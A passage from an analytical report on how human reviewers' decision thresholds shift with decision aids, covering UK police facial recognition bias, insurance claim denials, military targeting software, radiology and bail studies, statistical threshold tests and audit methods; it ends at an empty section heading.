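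The NPCC responded to the warning by ordering a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the NPCC reversed its decision the following month. In documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the NPCC acknowledged that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias. It also recorded a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and complaints that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

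The fall from 56% to 14% in the share of searches that returned possible matches is a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, about three times as large as the shift for either Kentucky's judges or ICE on the same scale. Police made 250,000 searches in 2024, so the change would have removed possible matches from nearly 9,000 searches a month.

If police pictures were as good as the laboratory's and the new setting was no stricter than 0.90, the system would still have returned at least 91.9% of the true matches. In that case, at most 15 of every 100 searches returned a true match before the change, and about 41 of the 56 that returned a possible match produced only the wrong people. On these assumptions, the lost matches that the forces complained about were mostly false leads.

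The size of the national database also suggests that the laboratory's false-positive rates are too low for real searches. It holds about a hundred times as many images as the test database, so each search has far more chances of finding a lookalike. If every comparison carried the same independent chance of a false match, a false-positive rate of 0.2% in the laboratory would become about 19% nationally, and a rate of 2.7% would become about 94%. The 94% figure must be too high if police were using 0.80, since only 56% of their searches returned anyone. The calculation also ignores differences in who is in the two databases.

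However, a stricter threshold would discard many more true matches from poor pictures than the laboratory's figures imply. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, whereas a frame from a shop camera may show half a face in bad light, and a true match from such a frame would score lower. The forces may therefore have lost a good number of real suspects. The NPCC could have found out how many by running pictures from solved cases through the software at both settings before choosing one.

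The dispute is also about how much harm a false match does. From a force's point of view, it does little if an operator glances at the photograph and rejects it, while a missed match may leave a rapist unidentified. On that view of the harms, the theory supports a lenient setting on the software, and the police position is reasonable. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of facial recognition in London's police, gave Wilding and Boffey the opposing view. He questioned whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias, and called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that wrong matches also waste police time.

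The police and the Home Office chose the setting without telling the people meant to oversee them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias over a year after police chiefs did. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given the ICO's regular contact with the police and the Home Office. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC), whose members hold police forces to account, found no evidence of harm in any individual case but thought this was "more by luck than design".

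### What the operators can catch

The case for a lenient setting depends on the operators and investigating officers, whom the laboratory did not test. The Home Office regards them as the safeguard against the software's bias, describes them as specially trained, and stresses that no decision is based on the algorithm alone.

An operator may find it hard to reject a false match because the software has already picked out the few faces among 19 million that most resemble the one in the picture. Comparing the two faces largely reuses the software's evidence, and the officer's check has the same weakness. If the operator and the officer each wrongly accept one false match in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their errors are independent, but nearly one in ten does when the same lookalikes fool them both. A different kind of evidence, such as where the person was at the time, would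 help more than looking at the photographs again.

When the National Police Chiefs' Council went back to the lower threshold, each photograph the system returned became weaker evidence than it had been the month before, so operators should have required a closer resemblance. After the laboratory's report, police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of the existing safeguards. Operators can't learn from such a reminder alone how much weaker the evidence is when the photograph shows a Black woman.

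As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw. Nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match. *Big Brother Can’t Watch What He Can’t See* (2026) has since described the case of Alvi Choudhury, whom police wrongly arrested after software matched him to a suspect. His photograph came from an earlier arrest that had led to no charges. His case alone can't show whether a stricter setting would have prevented the wrongful arrest.

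Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that human checks on retrospective facial recognition (RFR), the search of stored pictures, sometimes fail. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a match, and in a small number of cases heavy reliance on the result led to inappropriate action. Some users also submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The inspectors didn't measure how common these failures were, so their findings can't be turned into a false-positive rate for the whole process, but they do undermine an argument that assumes two careful checks.

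### More searches, and new software

The same inspectorate had earlier urged police forces to "fully exploit" face search and to check images from every investigation against the database before closing it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's account of the inspection, reports that searches rose from just over 250,000 in 2024 to 291,341 in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of the searches in the later period returned at least one possible match.

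The difference between the earlier 56% and this 74% is not enough to show that the threshold has fallen further, because the two figures may count different things, and a larger database or clearer pictures would also raise the share. The share of returned matches that are correct could also fall without any change in the threshold if forces now search in weaker cases, where the suspect is less likely to be in the database.

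The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in the laboratory's test, the new software found every person who was in the database and returned nobody for those who weren't, in all groups and at thresholds from 3052 to 3981. That is a large improvement in discriminability. With software this good, the police could choose a strict setting and miss very few matches, at least with clear pictures. With poor pictures, they will again have to trade missed matches against false ones, and the test photographs don't show at what point that happens.

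The old threshold also can't be carried over to replacement software, because the two programs score on different scales. Even upgrading the existing program could change the effect of a 0.80 setting. The database was still running version 5.5 when 5.9 was current, and the vendor said in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that later versions were more accurate and much less biased.

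In its separate *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to base the recommended settings on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor their fairness in use. It leaves later changes to the police as a matter of operational policy, which is how the threshold rose and fell within weeks in 2024. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (Home Office, 2026), published on 4 November, the government announced plans that may strengthen outside scrutiny: a law on facial recognition and a new independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. That body could start from the ICO's audits of five forces. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, the audits found that the forces complied with data protection rules less well when searching stored pictures than when using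 live cameras.

### Insurance denials in bulk

Most of the evidence on health insurance comes from company documents and former employees' accounts. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Rucker, Miller and Armstrong of ProPublica described a program that Cigna, a large US insurer, calls PxDx. The program checks whether Cigna accepts the test or procedure on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If not, a company doctor can sign the denial along with dozens of others, without opening any patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

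Cigna replied that the program mainly speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services and doesn't use AI. It also said the checks happen after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care, although a patient may have to pay the bill.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have been applying their own thresholds. The effective threshold was the program's list of accepted procedures. But the speed of the reviews doesn't show that this threshold was lower than the one a doctor with more time would have used. A mismatch between diagnosis and procedure may be good evidence that the policy doesn't cover a claim, and the patent examiners in the previous section flagged fewer cases when they had less time.

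ProPublica's report also contains better evidence that the program increased denials. In 2014, while considering whether to add a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated that the change would lead it to refuse about 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and would save $2.4 million. It also expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a denial from the program. These figures are forecasts, and they don't show how many of the refused tests were medically justified.

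UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm to predict how many days an older patient would need in a rehabilitation centre or nursing home. Ross and Herman (2023), in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, reported for the health news site STAT that managers told staff to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that narrows the margin from about 14 hours to five. If managers applied the target to an average over many patients, an employee could still approve a longer stay for one patient but would have to offset it with shorter stays for others.

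The company replied that it uses the prediction as a guide for planning care and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria. A 1% target is hard to reconcile with using the prediction only as a guide, whether or not employees met it. In the terms of McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the target was a penalty for overruling the aid. The target's effect on wrongful denials depends on how good the predictions were, which outsiders can't check.

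Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that only about 0.2% of patients appealed their denials and that over 90% of the appealed denials were overturned. If both figures are right, successful appeals account for fewer than two in every 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% figure can't be used to estimate the error rate among everyone else. Many of the other 99.8% were ill, and appealing is hard work, so the fact that they didn't appeal isn't evidence that their denials were correct. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and bad faith proceed. That spring, another judge allowed part of a similar case against Cigna to continue. Neither judge decided whether the denials were wrong.

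In January 2026, Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began a trial in which private companies in six states use AI to help review requests for certain procedures before treatment. Only a clinician can refuse a request, but Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. A company may therefore earn money when its reviewer wrongly refuses a procedure, but not when the reviewer wrongly approves one. This incentive is a reason to expect a low threshold for refusals and to check them, but it isn't evidence that reviewers have lowered the threshold.

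### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

Military systems are the most secret, and accounts of them are the hardest to verify. In *'Lavender'* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham described software that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, told him that the army had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

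The sources also said that the number of people marked depended on how broadly the army defined membership at the time, and that under a broader definition the software began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. If this is accurate, it bears on the threshold much more directly than the 20 seconds do. The army would have changed both what counted as a true case and how much evidence it required, so a check against the new definition would have counted some of the added people as correct.

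The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because nobody has published the scores, the cut-offs or a record of who was killed.

According to Abraham's sources, the army had checked a sample and found that the software was wrong about 10% of the time. That would mean a PPV of 90%, far higher than in breast screening. If the error rate held for all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 would have been marked in error. Gaza had roughly a million adults, so the false-positive rate would have been well under 1%. That rate would be very good in a screening programme, but it can be intolerable when the software scores a whole population and a flag may lead to a person's death.

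Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the US military's Maven system, which Palantir supplies, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds. The reviews of these targets were not public, and the strike rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many teams can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war. To estimate the time per review, an investigator would need the number of reviewers and the date each target entered the list.

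One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

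The officials' three explanations would require different remedies. If the files still listed the school as a military building, the evidence was wrong, and even a reviewer with a very strict threshold might have approved the strike. If somebody received a warning and went ahead anyway, the threshold was too low or the warning never reached the person applying the threshold. Reliance on AI could have contributed to either failure or to neither.

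## Estimating reviewers' thresholds from their records

Hospitals, courts and police forces record what each reviewer decides, and many of them later learn whether some of those decisions were right. Analysts can use these records to estimate individual thresholds, but they need more than a count of flags, because a reviewer's flag rate also depends on her discriminability and the mix of cases she sees. The radiologist in the first worked example, with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 0.5, flags 7.3% of women when 1% of them have cancer. If 5% had cancer, she would flag 9.8% with the same threshold.

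A harder problem is that the decision often prevents anyone from finding out whether it was correct. For example, nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Which cases are affected depends on the task.

| Task | Flag | Cases whose truth becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Diagnosis and antibiotics | Patients sent home untreated |
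| Bail | Cash bail | Defendants released without it |
| Scans for blood clots in the lung | Ordering a scan | Patients scanned |
| Traffic stops | Searching the car | Drivers searched |

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied how 3,199 radiologists read 4.7 million chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US veterans' health system. Hospitals typically give each X-ray to whoever is on call, so radiologists who work at the same place and time should see similar patients. The researchers counted a case as missed if the patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within ten days.

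Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. A similar move between radiologists ranked by missed cases would raise the chance of going home with undetected pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

The radiologists who diagnosed more patients with pneumonia also missed more cases. If they had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. Each extra diagnosis either catches a case or adds a false positive, so 100 extra diagnoses should prevent between 0 and 100 misses. An analyst who assumed that all the radiologists were equally good at telling pneumonia from other things would have to conclude that diagnosing and treating it makes people more likely to come back with it. The sensible explanation is that some radiologists are worse at telling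 the difference and also diagnose pneumonia more often.

Chan and colleagues then built a model to separate skill (their word for discriminability) from the weight each radiologist gives to misses and false positives. In the model, a radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is above a cut-off that suits her weights. Her diagnosis rate and her missed cases place her at one point on a graph of hit rate against false-positive rate. If the ROC curves have the shape the model assumes, only one curve passes through that point. That curve gives her skill, and its slope at the point gives the number of false positives she would accept to avoid one miss.

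On average, the radiologists treated a miss as 6.7 times as bad as a false positive, with a range from 5.6 to 7.9 between the 10th and 90th percentiles. This implies that the average radiologist diagnoses pneumonia once its probability reaches 13%, and that most have thresholds between 11% and 15%. Giving all radiologists the same skill would remove 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in misses. Giving them all the same relative weights for misses and false positives would remove 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and have no significant effect on misses.

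The finding that skill varies is more secure than these percentages. It assumes only that the radiologists had similar patients, and it was even clearer at the 44 sites where patients' ages were evenly spread among radiologists. The percentages also depend on the assumed shape of the curves and on an estimate that 5.1% of patients at risk had pneumonia. In the model, a radiologist who minds misses more looks the same as one who misjudges her own skill. The ordering physician also takes part in the diagnosis, so the estimates describe an effective threshold that isn't purely the radiologist's own.

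### Why a less skilled reader may need a lower threshold

Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 51 of whom have pneumonia, and both consider a miss 6.7 times as bad as a false positive. One has a d′ of 3 and the other a d′ of 2. The first two columns of the table show their results when each uses her best threshold. The last column shows the weaker radiologist's results when a manager has told her to diagnose pneumonia in no more patients than her colleague does.

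| | d′ of 3 | d′ of 2 | d′ of 2, colleague's diagnosis rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 76 | 97 | 76 |
| Missed cases, of 51 | 6 | 16 | 19 |
| False positives, of 949 | 31 | 62 | 44 |
| Cut-off, measured from the healthy peak | 1.84 | 1.51 | 1.68 |
| c | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Probability of pneumonia at the cut-off | 13% | 13% | 17% |

The weaker radiologist is right to diagnose more patients, because an image that looks fairly clear to her is less reassuring than one that looks fairly clear to her colleague. She also misses more cases, which matches the pattern in the veterans' hospitals. The manager's rule avoids about 18 false positives but causes roughly three more misses. That is fewer than six false positives avoided per additional miss, although everyone involved considers a miss as bad as 6.7 false positives.

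The table also shows that the radiologists' relative strictness depends on how the threshold is measured. Both require a 13% probability. The weaker one is more lenient when the threshold is measured from the healthy peak, and she wrongly diagnoses twice as many healthy patients. Yet she is stricter as measured by c.

Chan and colleagues reached the same conclusion by simulation. In their model, a fixed threshold means every radiologist diagnoses the same share of patients. Even the best fixed threshold left patients worse off than the radiologists' own choices. Thresholds tailored to each radiologist's skill brought a small gain. Pooling the judgements of two radiologists closed 35% of the gap between current practice and error-free diagnosis, assuming their errors were independent.

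The earlier argument that uniform thresholds would reduce errors in breast screening assumed that all radiologists had the same d′. If their d′ differs, an aid that pulls everyone towards one flag rate could do harm, unless it also helps weaker readers tell cases apart. But lower skill doesn't always justify a lower threshold. It would call for fewer flags if false positives were as bad as misses, or if a reader could barely tell cases apart and the condition was rare.

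Lenient and strict reviewers don't always differ in skill. Angelova and colleagues compared each bail judge with an algorithm set to release the same share of defendants, so a judge who differed from the algorithm only in preferred release rate would do as well as it did. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The minority of judges who beat the algorithm were spread evenly across the range of release rates, so a court couldn't have identified them from how often they released people.

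### Outcome tests

When the truth is known only for flagged cases, the usual method is to compare PPVs. The economist Gary Becker proposed this for lending. He reasoned that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, lenders must have held minority borrowers to a higher standard. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes this method, called the outcome test, as one of the most popular ways to detect discrimination.

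The flaw is that PPV averages over everyone who was flagged, while a threshold concerns only the borderline cases. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers, so the outcome test suggests that they search black drivers on weaker evidence, even though they apply the same threshold to everyone.

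The same arithmetic applies when a reviewer starts using a decision aid. If her flagged cases had a 50% chance of being true positives before she had the aid and a 75% chance afterwards, PPV would rise by half even if her threshold stayed at 10%. For the same reason, the PPV gap in the ScreenTrustCAD trial didn't reveal the consensus panel's threshold.

The flag rate and hit rate together are still not enough to determine a reviewer's threshold. In another example from Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of one group and find contraband in 39% of those searches. For a second group, the figures are 64% and 44%. These records fit a threshold of 30% for the first group and either 35% or 25% for the second equally well. The correct value depends on how widely risk varies within each group, which the records don't show.

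Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016), in *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, used 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients to model each doctor's borderline patients rather than the average patient. Borderline patients were those the doctor was nearly indifferent about scanning for a blood clot in the lung. Doctors who ordered the most scans found clots in the smallest share of them. Under the paper's preferred assumptions about costs and benefits, 84% of doctors scanned borderline patients for whom the harms outweighed the benefits. But Chan and colleagues point out that this method assumes doctors are equally good at ranking patients by risk. Some of the apparent overtesting could therefore come from doctors who can't tell which patients need a scan.

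### Threshold tests

Simoiu and colleagues proposed a threshold test, which estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. For each group of drivers in each police department, the records give the search rate and the share of searches that find something. These two numbers can't determine the three unknowns, which are the average risk, its spread and the threshold, so the test also relies on assumptions.

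- The risk that officers perceive follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.
- Each department applies one threshold to each group and searches every driver above it.
- Officers judge risk correctly, so that 30% of the drivers they put at 30% are carrying contraband.
- The average and the spread of risk each combine an effect of the group, which is the same in every department, with an effect of the department, which is the same for every group.

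The last assumption matters most because it leaves fewer unknowns than there are numbers in the records. With 100 departments and four groups, the records provide 800 numbers, and the assumption reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606.

Simoiu and colleagues applied the threshold test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) applied the method to medicine, where positivity rates alone were a poor guide to inequality in testing because infection was much more common among Black people than white people.

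The assumption that officers judge risk correctly is the hardest to accept when the test is applied to reviewers who use an aid. If officers overestimate the risk in one group, they search people whose real risk is low, and the test estimates a low threshold for that group when the actual problem is a mistaken belief. An aid with badly calibrated scores would have the same effect. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that the test takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out, which discourages people from using it.

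### A randomised trial of advice to a judge

Random assignment of the aid removes the need for most of these assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports interim results from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A program called the Public Safety Assessment scored every arrested person's risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one, and a formula turned the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The researchers chose at random whether the judge saw it.

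Slides that Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) presented under the same title give the counts. This table uses new crimes as the outcome.

| | Judge alone | Judge with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |
| No cash bail, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| No cash bail, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |

Nobody knows how many of the 238 or the 243 would have behaved well without cash bail, so the number of false positives in each group is unknown. The difference between the groups is not. Because chance decided who was in which group, about the same share of each would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judge either released these people correctly or wrongly set bail for them. The share correctly released rose by 0.7 percentage points, so the share of false positives must have fallen by 0.7 points. The same result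 follows from a simple rule:

change in false positives = change in flags + change in misses.

Here that is 0.4 − 1.1 = −0.7, with all three figures as percentages of all cases. The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the aid may have had no effect or a moderate one in either direction.

Whether such a change is an improvement normally depends on how bad a false positive is relative to a miss. Ben-Michael and colleagues try a wide range of values for this ratio. For each value, they multiply the change in false positives by the ratio, add the change in misses and test whether the evidence favours the aid, the judge alone or neither. A rough calculation from the raw counts favours neither at any ratio, for any of the three kinds of misconduct.

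The published ranges instead show when the judge alone does better than the recommendations would without a judge. The judge does better if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. The comparison is inconclusive for someone who considers a violent crime five times as bad as needless bail, a ratio of 0.2. The recommendations alone did not come out ahead at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. They called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the judge.

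The judge responded to the advice even though her bail rate stayed steady. The program produced a recommendation in every case, including those where she didn't see it, so the counts allow a comparison of her decisions in similar cases with and without the advice.

| Recommendation | Bail rate if unseen | Bail rate if seen | Apparent shift in cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% | 52% | Down 0.21 |
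| No cash bail | 15% | 11% | Up 0.16 |

The contingent criterion model predicts these opposite shifts, though deference in some cases would produce the same pattern. The shifts nearly cancel out in the overall rate, and they didn't make the judge's decisions detectably more accurate. The trial may also understate the aid's effect, because seeing many recommendations could have changed how the judge handled cases without one.

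### How much readers differ without an aid

Any change an aid makes has to be judged against the differences that already exist between reviewers. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) provides such a baseline for breast screening, using records from 2012 to 2014 on 401,682 women. Two readers interpreted each woman's mammograms without knowing each other's opinion.

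The readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screening and 97.2% at later ones, but most of this agreement was on women whom neither reader would recall. Of the women whom at least one reader flagged, both flagged only 48% at first screenings and 46% at later ones.

Quinn and colleagues classed a reader's recall rate at first screenings as low if it was 6% or less and high if it was 10% or more. A reader who recalls 6% of women and one who recalls 10% have cut-offs about 0.27 standard deviations apart, if they see similar women. That is larger than the shift of 0.2 in the first worked example, which raised false positives by 45%. A clinic could therefore see a change of that size because different people were on duty.

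Agreement was lowest when both readers had high recall rates, and Quinn and colleagues found that two such readers seemed to recall different extra women. If readers ranked women in the same order and differed only in their thresholds, the two would mostly recall the same ones. The finding supports the conclusion from the chest X-rays that readers don't share one ranking, so an aid could change which women they recall without changing how many.

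### Before and after an aid arrives

The simplest application is to compare the same reviewers before and after they start using an aid. Suppose a group of radiologists flags 9% of patients and misses pneumonia in 1.5% before the aid arrives, and flags 11% afterwards. If misses fall to 1.2%, false positives rise by 1.7 percentage points, or nearly six for each extra case found, which a lower threshold could explain. If misses rise to 1.8%, a lower threshold can't explain the change, and the radiologists must have become worse at distinguishing patients with pneumonia from those without it. The estimated shifts of about 0.4 for Kentucky's judges and US immigration officers are based only on flag rates, so they are valid only if discriminability stayed the same.

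This comparison needs a record of each reviewer's own decision before any discussion, similar cases before and after the aid is introduced, and the same method of finding missed cases in both periods. A hospital could improve the comparison by turning the aid on for randomly chosen cases or sites, as Dane County did. It should also record the aid's output on the cases where reviewers don't see it, because otherwise it can't separate how reviewers respond to a flag from how they respond when the aid doesn't flag a case.

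Missed cases are often too rare to support conclusions about individual reviewers. If the radiologist in the first worked example lowers her threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, 10,000 mammograms are enough to show the rise in false positives clearly, but not the drop in missed cancers from 31 to 24. She would have to read nearly 50,000 mammograms before the change and as many after it to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant drop. At 5,000 a year, the minimum for readers in the English trial that supplied Quinn and colleagues' data, each period would last about ten years. Programmes can pool their readers' records, but then they learn only about the average threshold.

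Triage also makes reviewers harder to compare. If software clears some cases and sends the difficult ones to senior staff, reviewers see different mixes of cases, and their flag and miss rates change even if their thresholds don't. The rule for false positives still works for the programme as a whole, provided that somebody follows up the cases that no person read. The threshold test is harder to justify, because it would require the aid to change the spread of risk in the same way at every site.

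None of these methods works when the correct decision usually stays unknown whichever way the reviewer decided. An insurer rarely learns whether a claim it paid was justified, and it learns of a wrongful denial mainly when the patient appeals. Its records can show that denials rose after it introduced a program, but to find out whether its doctors' threshold for denial fell, it would have to pay someone to review a random sample of both paid and denied claims.

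## How thresholds could be stated, measured and audited

An insurer could estimate the threshold its doctors apply by reviewing a random sample of claims. To judge whether that threshold is right, the insurer must first decide what threshold it wants. Auditors therefore start with a written criterion and then compare people's decisions with it.

### Putting the threshold in writing

An institution can state its threshold most directly as a ratio, the number of false positives it will accept to avoid one more miss. If this ratio is R, a case is flagged once its probability reaches 1/(1 + R). Suppose the screening programme in the first worked example adopts the ratio of 32 that the NICE guideline implies. With a prevalence of 1% and a d′ of 2, the best c is 0.56. Radiologists applying it would flag 6.5% of women, and 10.3% of those flagged would have cancer.

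Radiologists can't aim for a c of 0.56 while looking at an image, so the programme may prefer to set acceptable ranges for flag rate and PPV. If it would accept any ratio from 25 to 40, the flag rate should be between 5.1% and 7.9%, and the PPV between 8.9% and 12.1%. These ranges depend on prevalence and on how well the radiologists read, so the programme should also record the ratio and recalculate the ranges when either factor changes.

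A reading outside the band calls for an investigation, because several different changes can cause it.

| | Flag rate | PPV | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: d′ of 2, c of 0.5, 1% prevalence | 7.3% | 9.5% | 69% |
| Threshold falls to 0.3 | 10.3% | 7.3% | 76% |
| Prevalence rises to 5% | 9.8% | 35.3% | 69% |
| Radiologists read less well: d′ of 1.8, c of 0.4 | 10.3% | 6.7% | 69% |

The positive predictive value (PPV) shows when a higher flag rate comes from a sicker population, but it barely distinguishes a lower threshold from less accurate reading. Those two differ mainly in the hit rate, the share of true cases that are flagged, so auditors also have to look for missed cases, even though these are the hardest to find.

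The criterion also needs a named owner. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, makes a similar point about human oversight in general, saying that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight exists. The evidence it lists includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, and what triggers an intervention. The threshold's owner should also control caseloads and staff targets, because someone who controls only the software's cut-off can't correct a shift caused by a manager halving the time for each case.

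### Recording the first judgment

The next step is to record the reviewer's judgment before she sees the aid's output, then the output, then her final decision. Laboratory experiments have tested this order as a way to protect people's judgment, but auditors would use it mainly to measure separate error rates for the reviewer, the aid and the two together, and to see which of the aid's outputs changed her mind.

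Institutions needn't get the reviewer's unaided answer in every case. In a random tenth of cases, the software could hide its output until she has answered. She shouldn't be able to tell in advance which cases these are, or she may read them more carefully.

Using a decision aid can change even the judgments people make before they see its output. After a year with the software, a radiologist may look less thoroughly because she expects it to catch what she misses, or flag more readily because triage has changed her caseload. Her first answer would already reflect either change, so the institution still needs a baseline unaffected by earlier use of the aid.

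### Checking cases that nobody flagged

Flagged cases usually get a further check but cleared ones often don't, so an audit should review a random sample drawn from all cleared cases, including those that software cleared without human review.

How much such a sample reveals depends on how common missed cases are. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) describes a subway baggage screening experiment that included an arrangement in which the software hid every bag it judged safe. Forbidden items were in 30% of bags. If the software was set to be right 70% of the time, it would hide 58 of every 100 bags, including nine with a forbidden item. An auditor who opened 50 hidden bags would expect to find forbidden items in about eight of them.

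In the breast screening example, the radiologist clears about 9,270 of 10,000 women, and 31 of them have cancer. An auditor who checked 300 of the cleared women would expect to find one cancer. Finding none would still be compatible with a miss rate of 1% among cleared women, three times the real rate.

Banks have a partial solution. Their software raises an alert when a customer's transactions pass certain limits, and analysts then decide whether to report the customer for possible money laundering. To test a limit, a bank can have analysts investigate a sample of transactions that fell just short of it, a method called below-the-line testing. If many of these are suspicious, the limit is too high.

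This method concentrates on borderline cases, where misses are more common. It also estimates the probability that a case near the threshold is a true one, which PPV can't do. A hospital could copy it by asking radiologists to score their suspicion from 0 to 100 and checking more of the cases just below their cut-off. It would also need to check some cases with much lower scores, since a patient whose image looked entirely normal may still have a tumour.

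Whoever checks the sample could be stricter if they know that colleagues cleared every case in it. Mixing in some flagged cases would prevent this. A second opinion can also be wrong, so for cancer the hospital should wait for later diagnoses as well.

### Logging every change

The last routine step is to keep a dated log of anything that could move the effective threshold, including cut-offs, software versions, new scanners, and changes to the display, caseload targets or rules for settling disagreements. In 2024, the police chiefs raised and then lowered the face-match threshold within about a month. Users can also change thresholds. Innolitics reproduces the description of a prostate cancer planning program in which the user selects the threshold that determines where the software draws the edge of a tumour.

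After each technical change, the institution can run a fixed set of stored cases through the software and count how many it flags. This takes hours instead of years. If the change is a new scanner, the set should include images from it. However, this tests only the software. An update that raises the share of flagged images from 6% to 9% may change radiologists' decisions substantially or hardly at all, and the institution can find out only by examining those decisions.

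### Planted cases

Institutions that rarely learn the correct answer, or learn it too late, can insert cases with known answers into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Airports do this routinely through Threat Image Projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and after the screener responds, it displays a message that the threat was fake. The share of fake threats she catches estimates her hit rate. Since almost no real bag contains a bomb or a gun, the share of ordinary bags she stops for a threat is close to her false-positive rate. These two rates can be used to calculate d′ and c for each screener, at least for threats like those in the picture library.

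Forensic laboratories need to plant both matching and non-matching pairs in their casework. Nobody can independently confirm most real fingerprint or bullet comparisons, so a laboratory can't assume that its ordinary cases are non-matches. Planted non-matching pairs test for false matches, which could lead to an innocent person's conviction. Ideally these pairs would be close lookalikes, since database searches tend to return those. Many laboratories give examiners declared proficiency tests, but an examiner who knows she is being tested may work more carefully than usual. In a blind test, a manager prepares a mock case that looks like one from the police and sends it through the normal channels. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves that city's police, has run such a programme since 2015.

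A planted case tests the effective threshold only if it goes through the decision aid as well as the person. If a machine adds a fake bomb after its detection software has analysed the bag, the screener sees a threat that the software hasn't marked. Her response then shows only the threshold she uses when the software marks nothing.

### Planted cases can move the threshold

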